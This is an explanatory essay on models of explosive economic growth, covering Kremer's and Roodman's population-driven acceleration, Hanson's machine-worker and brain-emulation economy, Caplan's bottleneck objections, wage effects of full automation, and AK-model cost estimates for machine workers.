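Suppose β is one half and land's share is one third. In the Malthusian economy, the population's growth rate is then proportional to p^0.83, so it rises without limit. If population instead grows by 1% a year whatever people's income, technology's growth rate settles at 1% / β, or 2% a year. If population stops growing, technology's growth rate falls towards zero. The three cases differ only in how many people are looking for ideas, since ideas become harder to find at the same pace in each.

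This explanation is incomplete. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person grew by a steady 1.7% a year over the same period. If income per person depends on the number of inventors, its growth should have slowed unless something else made up for the difference. A rising share of people working in research may have done so, but that share can't rise forever.

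Roodman also studied the question with growth theory. Solow's model produces steady growth because population and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman let capital, skills, population and technology all depend on output, and found that steady growth almost never occurs. Under plausible assumptions, the economy either explodes or decays.

Machines that do research would restore the link between greater wealth and more researchers. A richer world could buy more of them, just as a better-fed one used to raise more people, and their numbers would not be held back by the fall in birth rates that comes with rising incomes. A reader's review of the essay *1960 the Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* makes this point about AI systems that can copy themselves, arguing that population growth would no longer be the main constraint. The argument requires machines that can find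 new ideas, because machines that only did routine work could multiply with output without making technology improve any faster.

### How much the early figures can show

The claim that growth accelerated for ten thousand years depends on ancient history, though this reasoning about machines doesn't. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel found almost no evidence that the industrial revolution continued an older trend. He traced Kremer's population figures for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

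Archaeological and documentary evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement about past populations. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) reports that serious estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman empire under Augustus and by a factor of twenty for the Americas in 1492. The oldest figures are even less reliable. Hanson uses a population of half a million around 750,000 BC, but Roodman found an apparent error in the source of that figure. The source multiplies inhabited area by population density, and its own inputs give 9.65 million.

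World output doesn't provide an independent check, because Roodman had estimates of income per person for only two dates in the Common Era before 1500, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income moved with population.

Kremer's appendix lists several population series, and comparing them shows how much depends on the population estimate for around AD 1. The table pairs each of three series with the same starting figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC.

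| Compiler of the estimates | People around AD 1 | Average doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Average doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| Clark | 256 million | 1,670 years | 2,010 years |
| Durand | 300 million | 1,610 years | 1,960 years |

Growth speeds up in the first row, the series Kremer mainly used, and slows down in the other two. If 10 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, as some estimates suggest, growth in those two rows was about equally fast in both periods.

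A fourth series, by Edward Deevey, has 87 million people in 4000 BC, against 7 million in Kremer's main series. In Deevey's figures, population grew quickly for four thousand years after farming began, then a sixth as fast for the next four thousand. That looks much more like a one-off transition than a smooth acceleration. Yet Kremer's regression gives almost the same slope for Deevey's series (0.522) as for Kremer's own (0.524). The farming era has little effect on the slope because the large populations and high growth rates of the past few centuries determine it.

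Kremer checked whether the pattern held before industrialization and found that it did in most periods if he gave long intervals more weight. Garfinkel ran a similar regression on data up to 1700 and estimated that the power corresponding to B lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which corresponds to exponential growth, but excludes Kremer's value of 1.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a power of 1, whereas any power above zero leads to infinity. This is a fair point about the mathematics, and the top of Garfinkel's range is close to Roodman's own 0.55. But the range runs from slight deceleration to strong acceleration, so it doesn't support either side.

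Newer methods have not settled the matter. Garfinkel looked at population estimates that archaeologists infer from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in a region. These estimates suggest that population surged separately in each region as intensive farming began there. Roodman called this his favourite part of the critique, though Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the estimates provide no useful evidence on the question. One widely used recent database of world population seems to add little, since Roodman found that it mostly interpolates between the older estimates.

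### One curve or several transitions

Because the early data are so poor, much of the argument is about which account to prefer by default. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions. Three separate exponentials require three growth rates and two transition dates, and they fit badly after 1500, when the data are best. He thought that people take the three-mode account seriously mainly because of a traditional belief in two revolutions, and that this belief rests on the same guesswork as the population figures.

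Garfinkel answered that economic historians have better reasons than that. Farming economies relied on plants for food, animal feed and fuel, so energy per person could not rise very far until coal removed the limit. The timing and place are also hard to explain with a theory based on population size. China had about thirty times Britain's population in the eighteenth century but contributed few of the important inventions.

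Kremer's model can explain part of this. It applies to regions that share ideas, so it doesn't predict that the most populous country will be the most inventive, and Kremer allowed research productivity to vary with income and institutions. But explaining more of history by such differences leaves less for population to explain. Garfinkel also noted that much of China's growth between AD 200 and 1800 came from new crops and newly farmed land, neither of which obviously resulted from having more inventors.

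The economic historian Anton Howes added that total output can hide changes in technology. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, since most people worked in farming. Innovation could therefore have accelerated steadily for centuries before the growth figures showed it, so a sudden rise in measured growth doesn't prove a sudden change in the pace of innovation.

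Current data can't separate the two accounts. Both allow for slow growth under farming and rapid growth since, and neither predicts recent decades well without some addition. But they differ on how very fast growth would arrive. If growth depends on the size of the economy, as in Roodman's model, output has to become much larger before it can double in a month. The table follows his curve with B = 0.55, starting from the actual growth rate of 2000–2019 and leaving out shocks.

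| Pace of growth | Output, compared with 2019 | Time left before the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 19 years | 1 | 50 years |
| 30% a year | 36 times | 7 years |
| Doubling in a year | 210 times | 2.6 years |
| Doubling in a month | 19,000 times | 80 days |

On this curve, growth takes more than four years to rise from 30% a year to a doubling every year, and another two and a half years to reach a doubling every month. In Hanson's account, a new mode can double every few weeks from the start, while it is still a small part of an economy about the size of today's. A small industry that kept doubling every few weeks as it grew would support Hanson's account, whereas growth that sped up across the whole economy as output rose would support Roodman's.

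The choice between the two accounts matters less for predicting whether growth will accelerate again. Garfinkel thought that someone convinced of the episodic account could reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on their starting assumptions. Roodman observed that if each new mode is much faster than the last, a series of them also heads towards infinity.

Both the B of 0.55 and Hanson's speed-ups come from economies of human workers, who need land to feed them and take nearly two decades to grow up. How fast an economy of machines could grow depends on what it costs to make another worker and how long that takes.

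## Workers that can be copied: Hanson's model and the emulation economy

In the late 1990s, Hanson wrote *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a short theoretical paper on how cheap machine workers would affect growth. He took the standard growth model, added computers whose price keeps falling, and let some of them replace people. With numbers he considered conservative, the world economy in the model eventually doubles every 18 months. His better-known forecast of a doubling every month came later and rests on different arguments.

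### Computers as tools and as workers

Hanson's production function has three inputs besides technology:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including people's education. Ordinary computers are tools that make workers more productive. Machines that can replace workers enter the formula through labour:

L = H + U,

where H is the number of human workers and U the number of machine workers. One unit of U does exactly what one person does, so the two are perfect substitutes. A machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer, P.

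At first P is so high that nobody buys machine workers. A buyer has to earn interest on the purchase price and also make up for the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. The purchase therefore pays only if the yearly wage for the work is at least

(I + d) × P,

where I is the interest rate and d the rate at which computer prices fall. If prices halve every two years, d is 0.347. With interest at 5%, a machine that costs $100,000 has to do work worth about $40,000 a year.

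Until machine workers pay for themselves, the workforce is entirely human, and wages rise in step with output per person. After that, firms keep buying machines until a worker's wage equals the yearly cost of a machine. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices do, unless interest rates rise very rapidly.

The switch also changes the economy's long-run growth rate. Let g_A be the growth rate of technology and g_H that of the human population. Before the switch, output grows at

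g = (g_A + α × g_H + γ × d) / (1 − β − γ),

and afterwards at

g = (g_A + (α + γ) × d) / (1 − α − β − γ).

In the numerator, labour's share α now multiplies the rapid fall in computer prices instead of the slow growth of the human population. The denominator gets smaller because labour can now be accumulated, as extra output pays for extra workers.

In Hanson's example, α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years. Before the switch, growth is

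(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 0.043,

or 4.3% a year, which doubles output in 16 years. After it, growth is

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 0.45,

or 45% a year, which doubles output in about 18 months. The number of machines grows faster still, at about 80% a year, because each one keeps getting cheaper.

### What produces the 45%

The table varies the example. Hanson calculated the first three rows, and the last two apply his formula to slower falls in computer prices.

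| Assumptions after the switch | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's example | 45% | 18 months |
| Jobs reserved for humans keep a 5% share | 31% | 27 months |
| All shares a fifth larger, general technology slower | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Computer prices stay constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

The tenfold jump in growth depends on computers getting cheaper. If their price never changed, as in the last row, growth would be 2.9% before machines replaced people and 4.3% after, an increase of about half.

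The formula also applies the falling price to everything a machine worker needs. Hanson based the assumed price decline on computer hardware, which had been getting cheaper much faster than other goods. But a machine worker also needs electricity, space and perhaps a robot body. If these made up half of its cost and their price stayed constant, the total cost could never fall by more than half, and growth would eventually drop back into single digits.

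The third row is about returns to scale. Hanson's shares add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. He chose strongly diminishing returns so that growth would settle at a steady rate, although economists more often assume constant returns. Raising the sum to 0.92 cuts the doubling time to less than six months.

Hanson made two further assumptions that look generous: factories produce capital instantly, and it never wears out. Neither affects the 45%, which depends only on the shares and on how fast technology and computer prices change. Hanson did not discuss what happens without these assumptions, but if capital took a fixed time to build or wore out at a constant rate, output would be lower at every date and the economy would still reach its new growth rate, but later. Building times matter far more for the forecast of monthly doublings.

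Hanson expected readers to find the result hard to believe. He answered that his historical work at the time gave a median forecast of the economy doubling every one to two years from around 2025. That date has passed without any such change.

### Learning by doing and gradual automation

In the basic model, technology improves at the same pace however large the economy is. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. Each doubling of total past output raises general technology by about 17%, and each doubling of experience with computers cuts their price by about 46%. He chose these values to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time.

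This version is extremely sensitive to people's share of output. If that share falls from 25% to 24.1% because machines take over a little of their work, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 24%, no steady growth rate exists and growth accelerates without limit. In the basic model, the same fall to 24.1% shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. The learning rates that match past growth happen to put the economy very close to the threshold, so the result is more useful as evidence that feedback can be powerful than as a forecast of when growth will take off.

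The basic model also assumes that machines become able to do every human job at the same moment. In a more realistic version, Hanson ranked all types of job by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, they take over more of the jobs. Each type of job keeps a fixed share of the value of output, so a job that machines can't do slows growth but doesn't stop it.

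Suppose jobs are lined up by people's advantage over machines, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way along the line as it is a quarter of the way along. Hanson calculated that machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year. If output per person grew at a more ordinary 2%, the change would take six years. If people's advantage differed a hundredfold between those two points, it would take about sixteen years at the same 2% growth. The transition is therefore more sudden when people's advantage varies less from job to job.

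Hanson's final version separates hardware from software, and people's time from their education. It gives much the same results for growth and wages.

### Training one worker and copying it

Hanson thinks the first machines able to replace people across most jobs may well be brain emulations. In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he compared the economy's tasks to a landscape and the tasks that machines do best to an ocean around it. As machines improve, the water rises and covers more land. Emulations would have nearly the same abilities as the people they were copied from, so most human tasks would lie at almost the same height, on a broad plateau that a small further rise would flood almost completely.

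Hanson wrote that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars to make, but the first copy might cost only millions and the millionth a few thousand or less. Employers would train a few emulations intensively and then copy the best, so training a worker would cost no more than updating software. His talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) gives the example of an emulated plumber who splits into a thousand copies every morning, each of which does one two-hour job. All but one of the copies then end, and the remaining one takes the rest of the day off. It remembers a life of two-hour working days, though together the copies have spent nearly all their time at work.

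Hanson gave three reasons in the article for expecting faster growth. Factories could make workers far faster than families and schools can raise and train them, which he thought could double or quadruple growth rates on its own. Workers would also become cheaper as quickly as computers do. And because computers would make up so much of the economy, people and emulations would put more effort into improving them.

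Hanson focused on labour because it is the largest cost in the economy, and he argued that much of the income not paid as wages goes to labour indirectly. Even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was then less than a tenth of the US economy.

The same copying would push wages down. As long as an emulation earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another. Hanson expected competition to drive pay down to about the cost of hardware, energy, cooling, a little space and a network connection. In the talk he said only draconian worldwide intervention could prevent this. He had assumed an economy with little regulation, which is economists' standard reference point.

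### Why a month

In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on this scenario, Hanson settled on a doubling time of one month. His colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes the relevant passages in a review for Econlib (2016). Hanson based this figure partly on the historical pattern, which suggests a doubling time between a week and a month, though he called it a weak clue.

The rest of the case comes from manufacturing. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took equally long to make, a printer could copy itself in a week. If it took ten times as long, copying would take five weeks. Hanson concluded that existing technology could reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months, so his one-month estimate is near the fast end of that range.

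The printer is a weak guide to a whole economy. The parts it can't make presumably include its motors and electronics, which come from factories that are much harder to copy than a printer.

Hanson's formal model doesn't produce a one-month doubling time either. With the shares in his example, that would require computer prices to halve every 36 days. Alternatively, the sum of the shares would have to rise from 0.77 to about 0.98, close to constant returns. Growth would then depend mainly on how long the economy takes to copy itself, and the assumptions of instant production and no wear, which are harmless in the 18-month example, would become decisive.

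Hanson supposed that emulations could run at many speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. If the economy doubled every month, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience 83 years between doublings. This is a good answer to the objection that managers and engineers couldn't keep up with such an economy, but running emulations faster wouldn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

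Hanson later gave a looser forecast. In a text quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster".

### Substitutes by definition

The equation L = H + U is a strong claim about most machines, but for mental work it follows almost directly from what an emulation is. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain that an emulation matches a brain's outputs by reproducing, at some chosen level of detail, the processes inside the brain that cause them, whereas a simulation can match them by any method.

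They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. A faithful emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't.

A faithful emulation of an accountant can do what the accountant does, including tasks nobody has thought to list, and can learn new ones in the same way. Employers would not have to check whether it could handle each part of the job. But an AI system may far surpass people at one task and fail at the next, so someone has to show that it can replace people in each kind of work. With AI, L = H + U becomes true of the whole economy only when few exceptions are left.

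The guarantee covers only mental work. Hanson guessed in his 2012 talk that about 80% of emulations' work would be office work in virtual reality. The remaining fifth would be physical. A perfect copy of an electrician's mind can't rewire a house without a suitable body, so emulations could replace all labour only once robots were good and cheap enough. Some customers may also insist on a human, as in Hanson's 27-month variant.

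Assuming that emulations exist replaces a long list of questions about what AI can do with the single question of whether anyone can build a faithful copy of a brain, but it doesn't make the economic problem any easier for real machines.

### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan called the monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in the book. He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning, other regulation, natural resources and suitable locations. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. He wrote that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate.

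In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson said that most of Caplan's ten objections were about wording, but he took this one seriously. In a reply that Caplan quotes in a second Econlib post, Hanson wrote that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Obstacles may well have delayed those transitions, but people eventually overcame them. Obstacles could also delay the next transition, but the first city or country to remove them might quickly come to dominate the world, which is a strong reason to try.

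Caplan answered that doubling output every month means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He put the chance of emulations appearing within a century at 1%. If they did appear, he thought a one-in-a-million chance that output would start doubling monthly was a generous estimate. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

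In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson noted that Caplan seemed to accept what standard growth models imply once factories can make substitutes for workers. But Caplan objected that Hanson had applied those models mechanically to a situation they were never designed for.

Hanson's reply shows that huge jumps in growth have happened before, though the earlier ones led to doubling times of centuries and then decades, never weeks. Caplan did not show how slowly any particular bottleneck would have to expand. In a third post on Econlib, he went further, writing that the world economy will never double within a year. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments which part of the infrastructure no advance in technology could double in that time. Caplan gave a long list but did not identify such a part in it. Monthly doublings can still be considered unlikely without identifying one, because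 an economy needs thousands of different inputs and all the essential ones would have to keep pace.

Caplan also objected that everything in the book depends on which people get copied. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson quotes him as arguing that investors would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, so at least 90% of the book's details are wrong. This may be a serious problem for Hanson's account of how emulations would live, but it matters little for growth, since docile copies would fit L = H + U at least as well as independent-minded ones.

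### Whether wages must collapse

The fall in wages in Hanson's model depends on some of its particular assumptions. The economist Philip Trammell sets out the alternatives in a forum post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). Full automation would raise output but shrink workers' share of it. Wages depend on both, so people could still earn more than they do now if output grew enough.

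If robots enter every occupation, and factories and tools multiply along with them, the result resembles a larger human population. Under constant returns, a larger population with proportionally more equipment leaves wages unchanged. Many people instead reason that nobody will pay a human if a robot does the same job for the price of a little electricity. Trammell points out that this treats the whole economy like a single trade, such as plumbing, where pay would fall if robots entered that trade alone.

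Whether equipment keeps up with the number of workers depends on how much a robot costs relative to equipment. In Hanson's example, investors divide capital between robots and equipment so that both are equally profitable. Cheaper robots mean more robots per unit of equipment, so each extra worker, human or robot, adds less to output. If equipment earns a third of output, wages are proportional to the cube root of a robot's cost, so cutting that cost to an eighth halves wages.

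He summarises the effect of abundant capital as follows, for the case in which technology improves equally for all kinds of capital.

| Returns when all inputs grow together | Machines replace people well, but not perfectly | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Hanson's model belongs in the top right cell, since it combines perfect substitutes with shares that add up to 0.77. Machine workers also get cheaper much faster than other capital, which would push wages down even under constant returns. Trammell considers this mechanism important. If capital that works without people improves faster than capital that helps them, investors shift towards the first kind, and human workers end up with fewer tools. In his example, wages can then fall towards zero even though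 machines are not perfect substitutes.

Hanson's variant with jobs reserved for humans produces the opposite result. If customers always spend 5% of their money on services that only people can provide, those workers share 5% of a rapidly growing total, and their wages rise with world output. The dispute is therefore partly about customers' tastes, because better emulations still cannot satisfy someone who wants a human. Trammell took no position on which outcome is more likely. Matthew Barnett, who had written about the same question, replied that he found the conditions for wages below subsistence fairly plausible.

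Falling wages need not make people poor. If output doubles every month, the value of what people own also doubles on average, and even a small investment would soon pay for a comfortable life. Hanson compares humans in this economy to retirees. Caplan thought this made the scenario far better than Hanson's talk of subsistence wages suggests. Both descriptions assume that people own something when the transition begins and that nobody takes it from them. Someone with no savings and no claim on anyone else's would have to live on wages alone.

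### How close brain emulation is

After Hanson first described the scenario, a critic at the Cato Institute noted that Blue Brain, then the best-known brain simulation project, had modelled 10,000 neurons. The critic estimated that simulating a whole human brain would take about ten million more of the project's computers.

Computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese supercomputer to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. But they derived the wiring from MRI scans, which are far too coarse to show individual connections, so the model is not a copy of a human brain. Their program also saves memory by recomputing synapses as needed. That works for wiring generated by a rule, but a particular person's wiring would have to be measured and stored.

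Researchers lack data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every spike from at least 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Progress on wiring has been much faster. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections fell from about $16,500 for the first worm, in the 1980s, to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fruit fly's entire brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

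Within days, enthusiasts had connected the map to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and found that most did not show a fly brain turning what it senses into action. In several, a separate program trained on top of the wiring did this instead. A wiring map shows how many connections run between two neurons, but not how strong or slow each connection is, or how each neuron responds to its inputs.

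A deliberately absurd experiment shows how misleading lifelike behaviour can be. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the neural wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly.

To be useful workers in Hanson's scenario, emulations must be able to learn as well as move realistically. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the simulated fly Eon Systems demonstrated in March 2026 can't form memories. An emulated accountant with the same defect might answer questions for a while but could never get to know a client.

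Researchers expect to emulate the smallest brains first. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Forecasts for human brain emulation vary more.

- *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of about a 50% chance by 2064.
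- *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, places a working digital twin of the human brain at its twenty-year horizon.
- The Allen Institute, a research institute whose staff contributed to the 2025 report, describes human emulation as a matter of when, not if, and probably a few decades away.
- Max Schons, who led that report, gives the late 2040s and a cost of tens of billions of dollars in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He adds that the date could be off by 20 to 50 years and the cost by a factor of ten.

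These estimates are far more optimistic than Caplan's 1% within a century, though they come largely from people who work on the problem or study it closely. Schons's cost estimate also assumes further savings, since he calculates in the same essay that a first map of human wiring alone would cost about $100 billion if the work were simply scaled up from the mouse.

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, pieced together from many individuals' data, with no particular person's memories or personality. That removes one of the main attractions of Hanson's scenario, in which investors scan a few hundred outstanding workers and copy the skills those workers already have. A generic emulation would need an education first. If it could learn, its owners could train one and copy it; otherwise, every copy would be untrained.

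Copies share the price of a scan, so $50 billion spread over a million workers comes to $50,000 each. Running costs don't shrink this way. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest kind of model neuron would take about 20,000 of today's graphics processors, and that moving data between them would still cause delays. If renting one processor costs $2 an hour, an emulation at human speed costs at least $40,000 an hour, or 800 times as much as a worker paid $50 an hour. If computer prices halved every two years, as in Hanson's example, closing that gap would take about 19 years.

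## Growth when labour can be produced like capital

Most of the acceleration in Hanson's 18-month example came from computers getting cheaper every year. But growth would change even with fixed technology and prices if people could invest in producing workers as they now invest in equipment.

The simplest economy of this kind, in which machines that can do all human work build copies of themselves, grows at a steady rate. So does one in which machine workers also need equipment. Investors divide their money between the two in whatever proportion earns most, and under constant returns to scale that proportion is the same in a large economy as in a small one. Each dollar of capital therefore produces the same yearly output, m, however much capital already exists. If K is the total value of machine workers and equipment, s the fraction of output that people invest, and d the fraction of capital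 that wears out each year, then

Y = m × K

growth rate = s × m − d.

Economists call this the AK model, because they usually write A where this formula has m. The economy in this model can grow without any improvement in technology, but its growth rate stays constant. An economy with a thousand times as much capital has a thousand times as much output to invest, so its capital grows by the same percentage as before.

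### How well machines replace people

In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek examine what happens to growth as machines become better substitutes for people. The table gives the long-run results with population and technology held fixed. In the middle row, m₀ is output per unit of capital and a is capital's share of income, both today.

| Elasticity of substitution between machines and people | Long-run growth rate | Condition for lasting growth | Wages |
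|---|---|---|---|
| σ of one or less | 0 | Technology must keep improving | Level off |
| σ above one, human labour still useful | s × m₀ × a^(σ/(σ−1)) − d | Investment must outpace wear | Grow at 1/σ times the rate of output |
| Full automation (perfect substitutes) | s × m − d | Investment must outpace wear | Stay constant |

Today's economy belongs in the top row. It keeps growing because technology makes workers about 2% more productive each year.

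Moving down the table doesn't by itself make growth fast. In the earlier example, a year's output is worth a third of the capital stock, capital earns a third of income, and people invest a quarter of output. Before subtracting wear, long-run growth is 0.9% a year with σ = 2 and 2.5% with σ = 10. If machines became perfect substitutes for labour but produced no more per dollar than capital earns now, growth would be only 2.8%. Each dollar of machinery would add 11 cents of output a year, so a machine would take nine years to produce output worth its price.

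Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically, provided machines are not too slow to replicate. The example shows how strongly growth depends on this condition. They also assume that technology keeps improving the machines, so growth in their automated economies rises year after year.

In a version of Hanson's model in their review, if capital earns 30% of income, machine workers become worth buying once each costs less than about 2.3 times the value of the capital an average worker uses. American workers had about $390,000 of capital each in 2019, so a robot able to do any job would have been worth buying at $900,000.

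An economy that invested a fifth of its output in such robots and their equipment would grow by only 1.7% a year, before accounting for wear. Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually make full automation profitable even if robots never get cheaper. This seems right, but robots can be profitable long before they are cheap enough for the economy to grow fast.

Fast growth doesn't always require full automation. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes people. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) in consumer goods is 1, and capital earns a third of the income from them, then consumption grows by 10% a year when the stock of machines grows by 30%, and workers keep the other two thirds of the income. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case, because if σ were below 1, the shortage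 of workers would stop consumption from growing.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes another route. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks, and one machine does as much of each as one person. With fewer than nine machines per person, there are too few machines to do all the automated tasks, so people still do some of them. An extra machine then frees someone for the remaining 10%, which makes it worth exactly as much as an extra worker. Output grows as in the AK model, although automation is incomplete. Once there are more than nine machines per person, everyone works on the remaining 10%, and the shortage of people limits output again unless automation has advanced further. In the paper's simulations, full automation within five or twenty years makes growth about ten times faster than if automation continues at its usual pace.

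### What a machine worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu attached prices to the AK model. They used a Cobb-Douglas production function with a labour share of 0.7, and set the level of technology to match the United States in 2019, when 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion a year. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to machine workers and 30% to other capital. If a machine worker costs c dollars, the continuous growth rate is then

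growth rate = 1262 × s × c^(−0.7).

For c, they used Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 computer operations a second. At the price of a leading data-centre chip in 2023, that much computing cost about $15,000. Raising 15,000 to the power −0.7 gives 0.00119, and multiplying by 1262 and by a saving rate of 20% gives 0.30. Output would therefore grow by 30% a year and double every 2.3 years, even without any improvement in technology.

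At Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and growth falls to 6%. Growth would then reach 30% only if people invested their entire output. If the cost is $1,500, growth is 151%, or a doubling every five and a half months. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, computing becomes ten times cheaper in a little over eight years.

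The $15,000 covers only computing, not a robot body, and assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, growth would be 7%.

The formula also assumes that cheap workers can make up for a lack of equipment. If a machine worker costs $15,000, growth is fastest when each one has $6,400 of equipment, about a sixtieth of what an American worker has. Whether machine workers could be productive with so little depends on the elasticity of substitution between equipment and workers, whether human or machine. The formula sets this elasticity to one, although Erdil and Besiroglu elsewhere cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy. With those values, and everything else unchanged, growth is between 10% and 24%.

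The table shows how this elasticity interacts with the cost of a machine worker. The column for σ = 1 uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, and the other two use the same US figures with lower elasticities. All three columns assume that people invest 20% of output and that nothing wears out.

| Cost of a machine worker | Growth with σ = 1 | Growth with σ = 0.5 | Growth if every worker needs today's equipment (σ = 0) |
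|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 151% | 16% | 5.7% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 11% | 5.5% |
| $150,000 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |

When workers need equipment, making workers cheaper soon stops helping, because equipment becomes the main expense. The last column is probably too pessimistic, since today's capital includes houses, which machine workers don't need. Even so, monthly doublings look hard to achieve. With σ = 1, output could double monthly only if people reinvested all of it and a machine worker cost no more than $1,300. With σ = 0.5, doubling would take at least about nine months even if machine workers were free. Anything faster would require equipment much cheaper or more productive than today's.

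Growth also depends on how fast capital wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu leave this out of their main calculation, but they acknowledge that if all capital wore out at 30% a year, people would have to invest 40% of output to keep growth at 30%. With investment of 20%, growth would be zero. They price computing by assuming that a chip lasts three years, which means losing about a third of the stock each year. If chips wore out at that rate and other capital at 5% a year, their estimate of 30% growth would fall to about 9%.

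They also tested a delay between investment and working capital, and reported that it reduced growth only slightly. In their equations, an average delay of one year lowers growth from 30% to 24%, and one of three years lowers it to 19%. The effect on very fast growth is much larger. With a one-year delay, an economy that would otherwise double every month would double every three and a half months.

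### Where the saving comes from

The calculation assumes a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country today. The rate could be different in an economy where each dollar of capital produces $1.50 a year, as it would at $15,000 per machine worker. Trammell and Korinek point out that interest rates would have to match the return on capital. People might save far more at such rates, or less because they expect to be rich soon. Income would also move from workers to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of what they receive. If people invested half of output, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give growth of 75% instead of 30%.

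The transition could also weaken saving. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, note that workers' savings help to fund automation even as it may be reducing their wages. If wages fall too early, investment could run short. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital income, including income from machines, can fund further automation without workers' savings. In their model, automating more tasks can bring an economy closer to this point even if it lowers output for a while, because it shifts income towards the people whose savings pay for more machines.

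### The knife-edge objection

All these results rely on constant returns to capital once capital includes workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay responding to Erdil and Besiroglu and to Davidson, objects that this assumption is extremely fragile. If output is proportional to K^β, the AK model requires β to be exactly one. If β is even slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity at a finite date. The essay calls forecasts of explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics".

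This is correct about the distant future, but a value slightly above or below one takes a long time to have much effect. The table starts each economy at 30% growth and ignores wear.

| β | Growth after 10 years | Time until growth halves to 15% | Output by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4% | 1.7 years | 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 17% | 13 years | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 23% | 30 years | 512 times |
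| 0.95 | 26% | 63 years | 520,000 times |
| 1 | 30% | Never | – |
| 1.05 | 35% | Never (it doubles after 35 years) | – |

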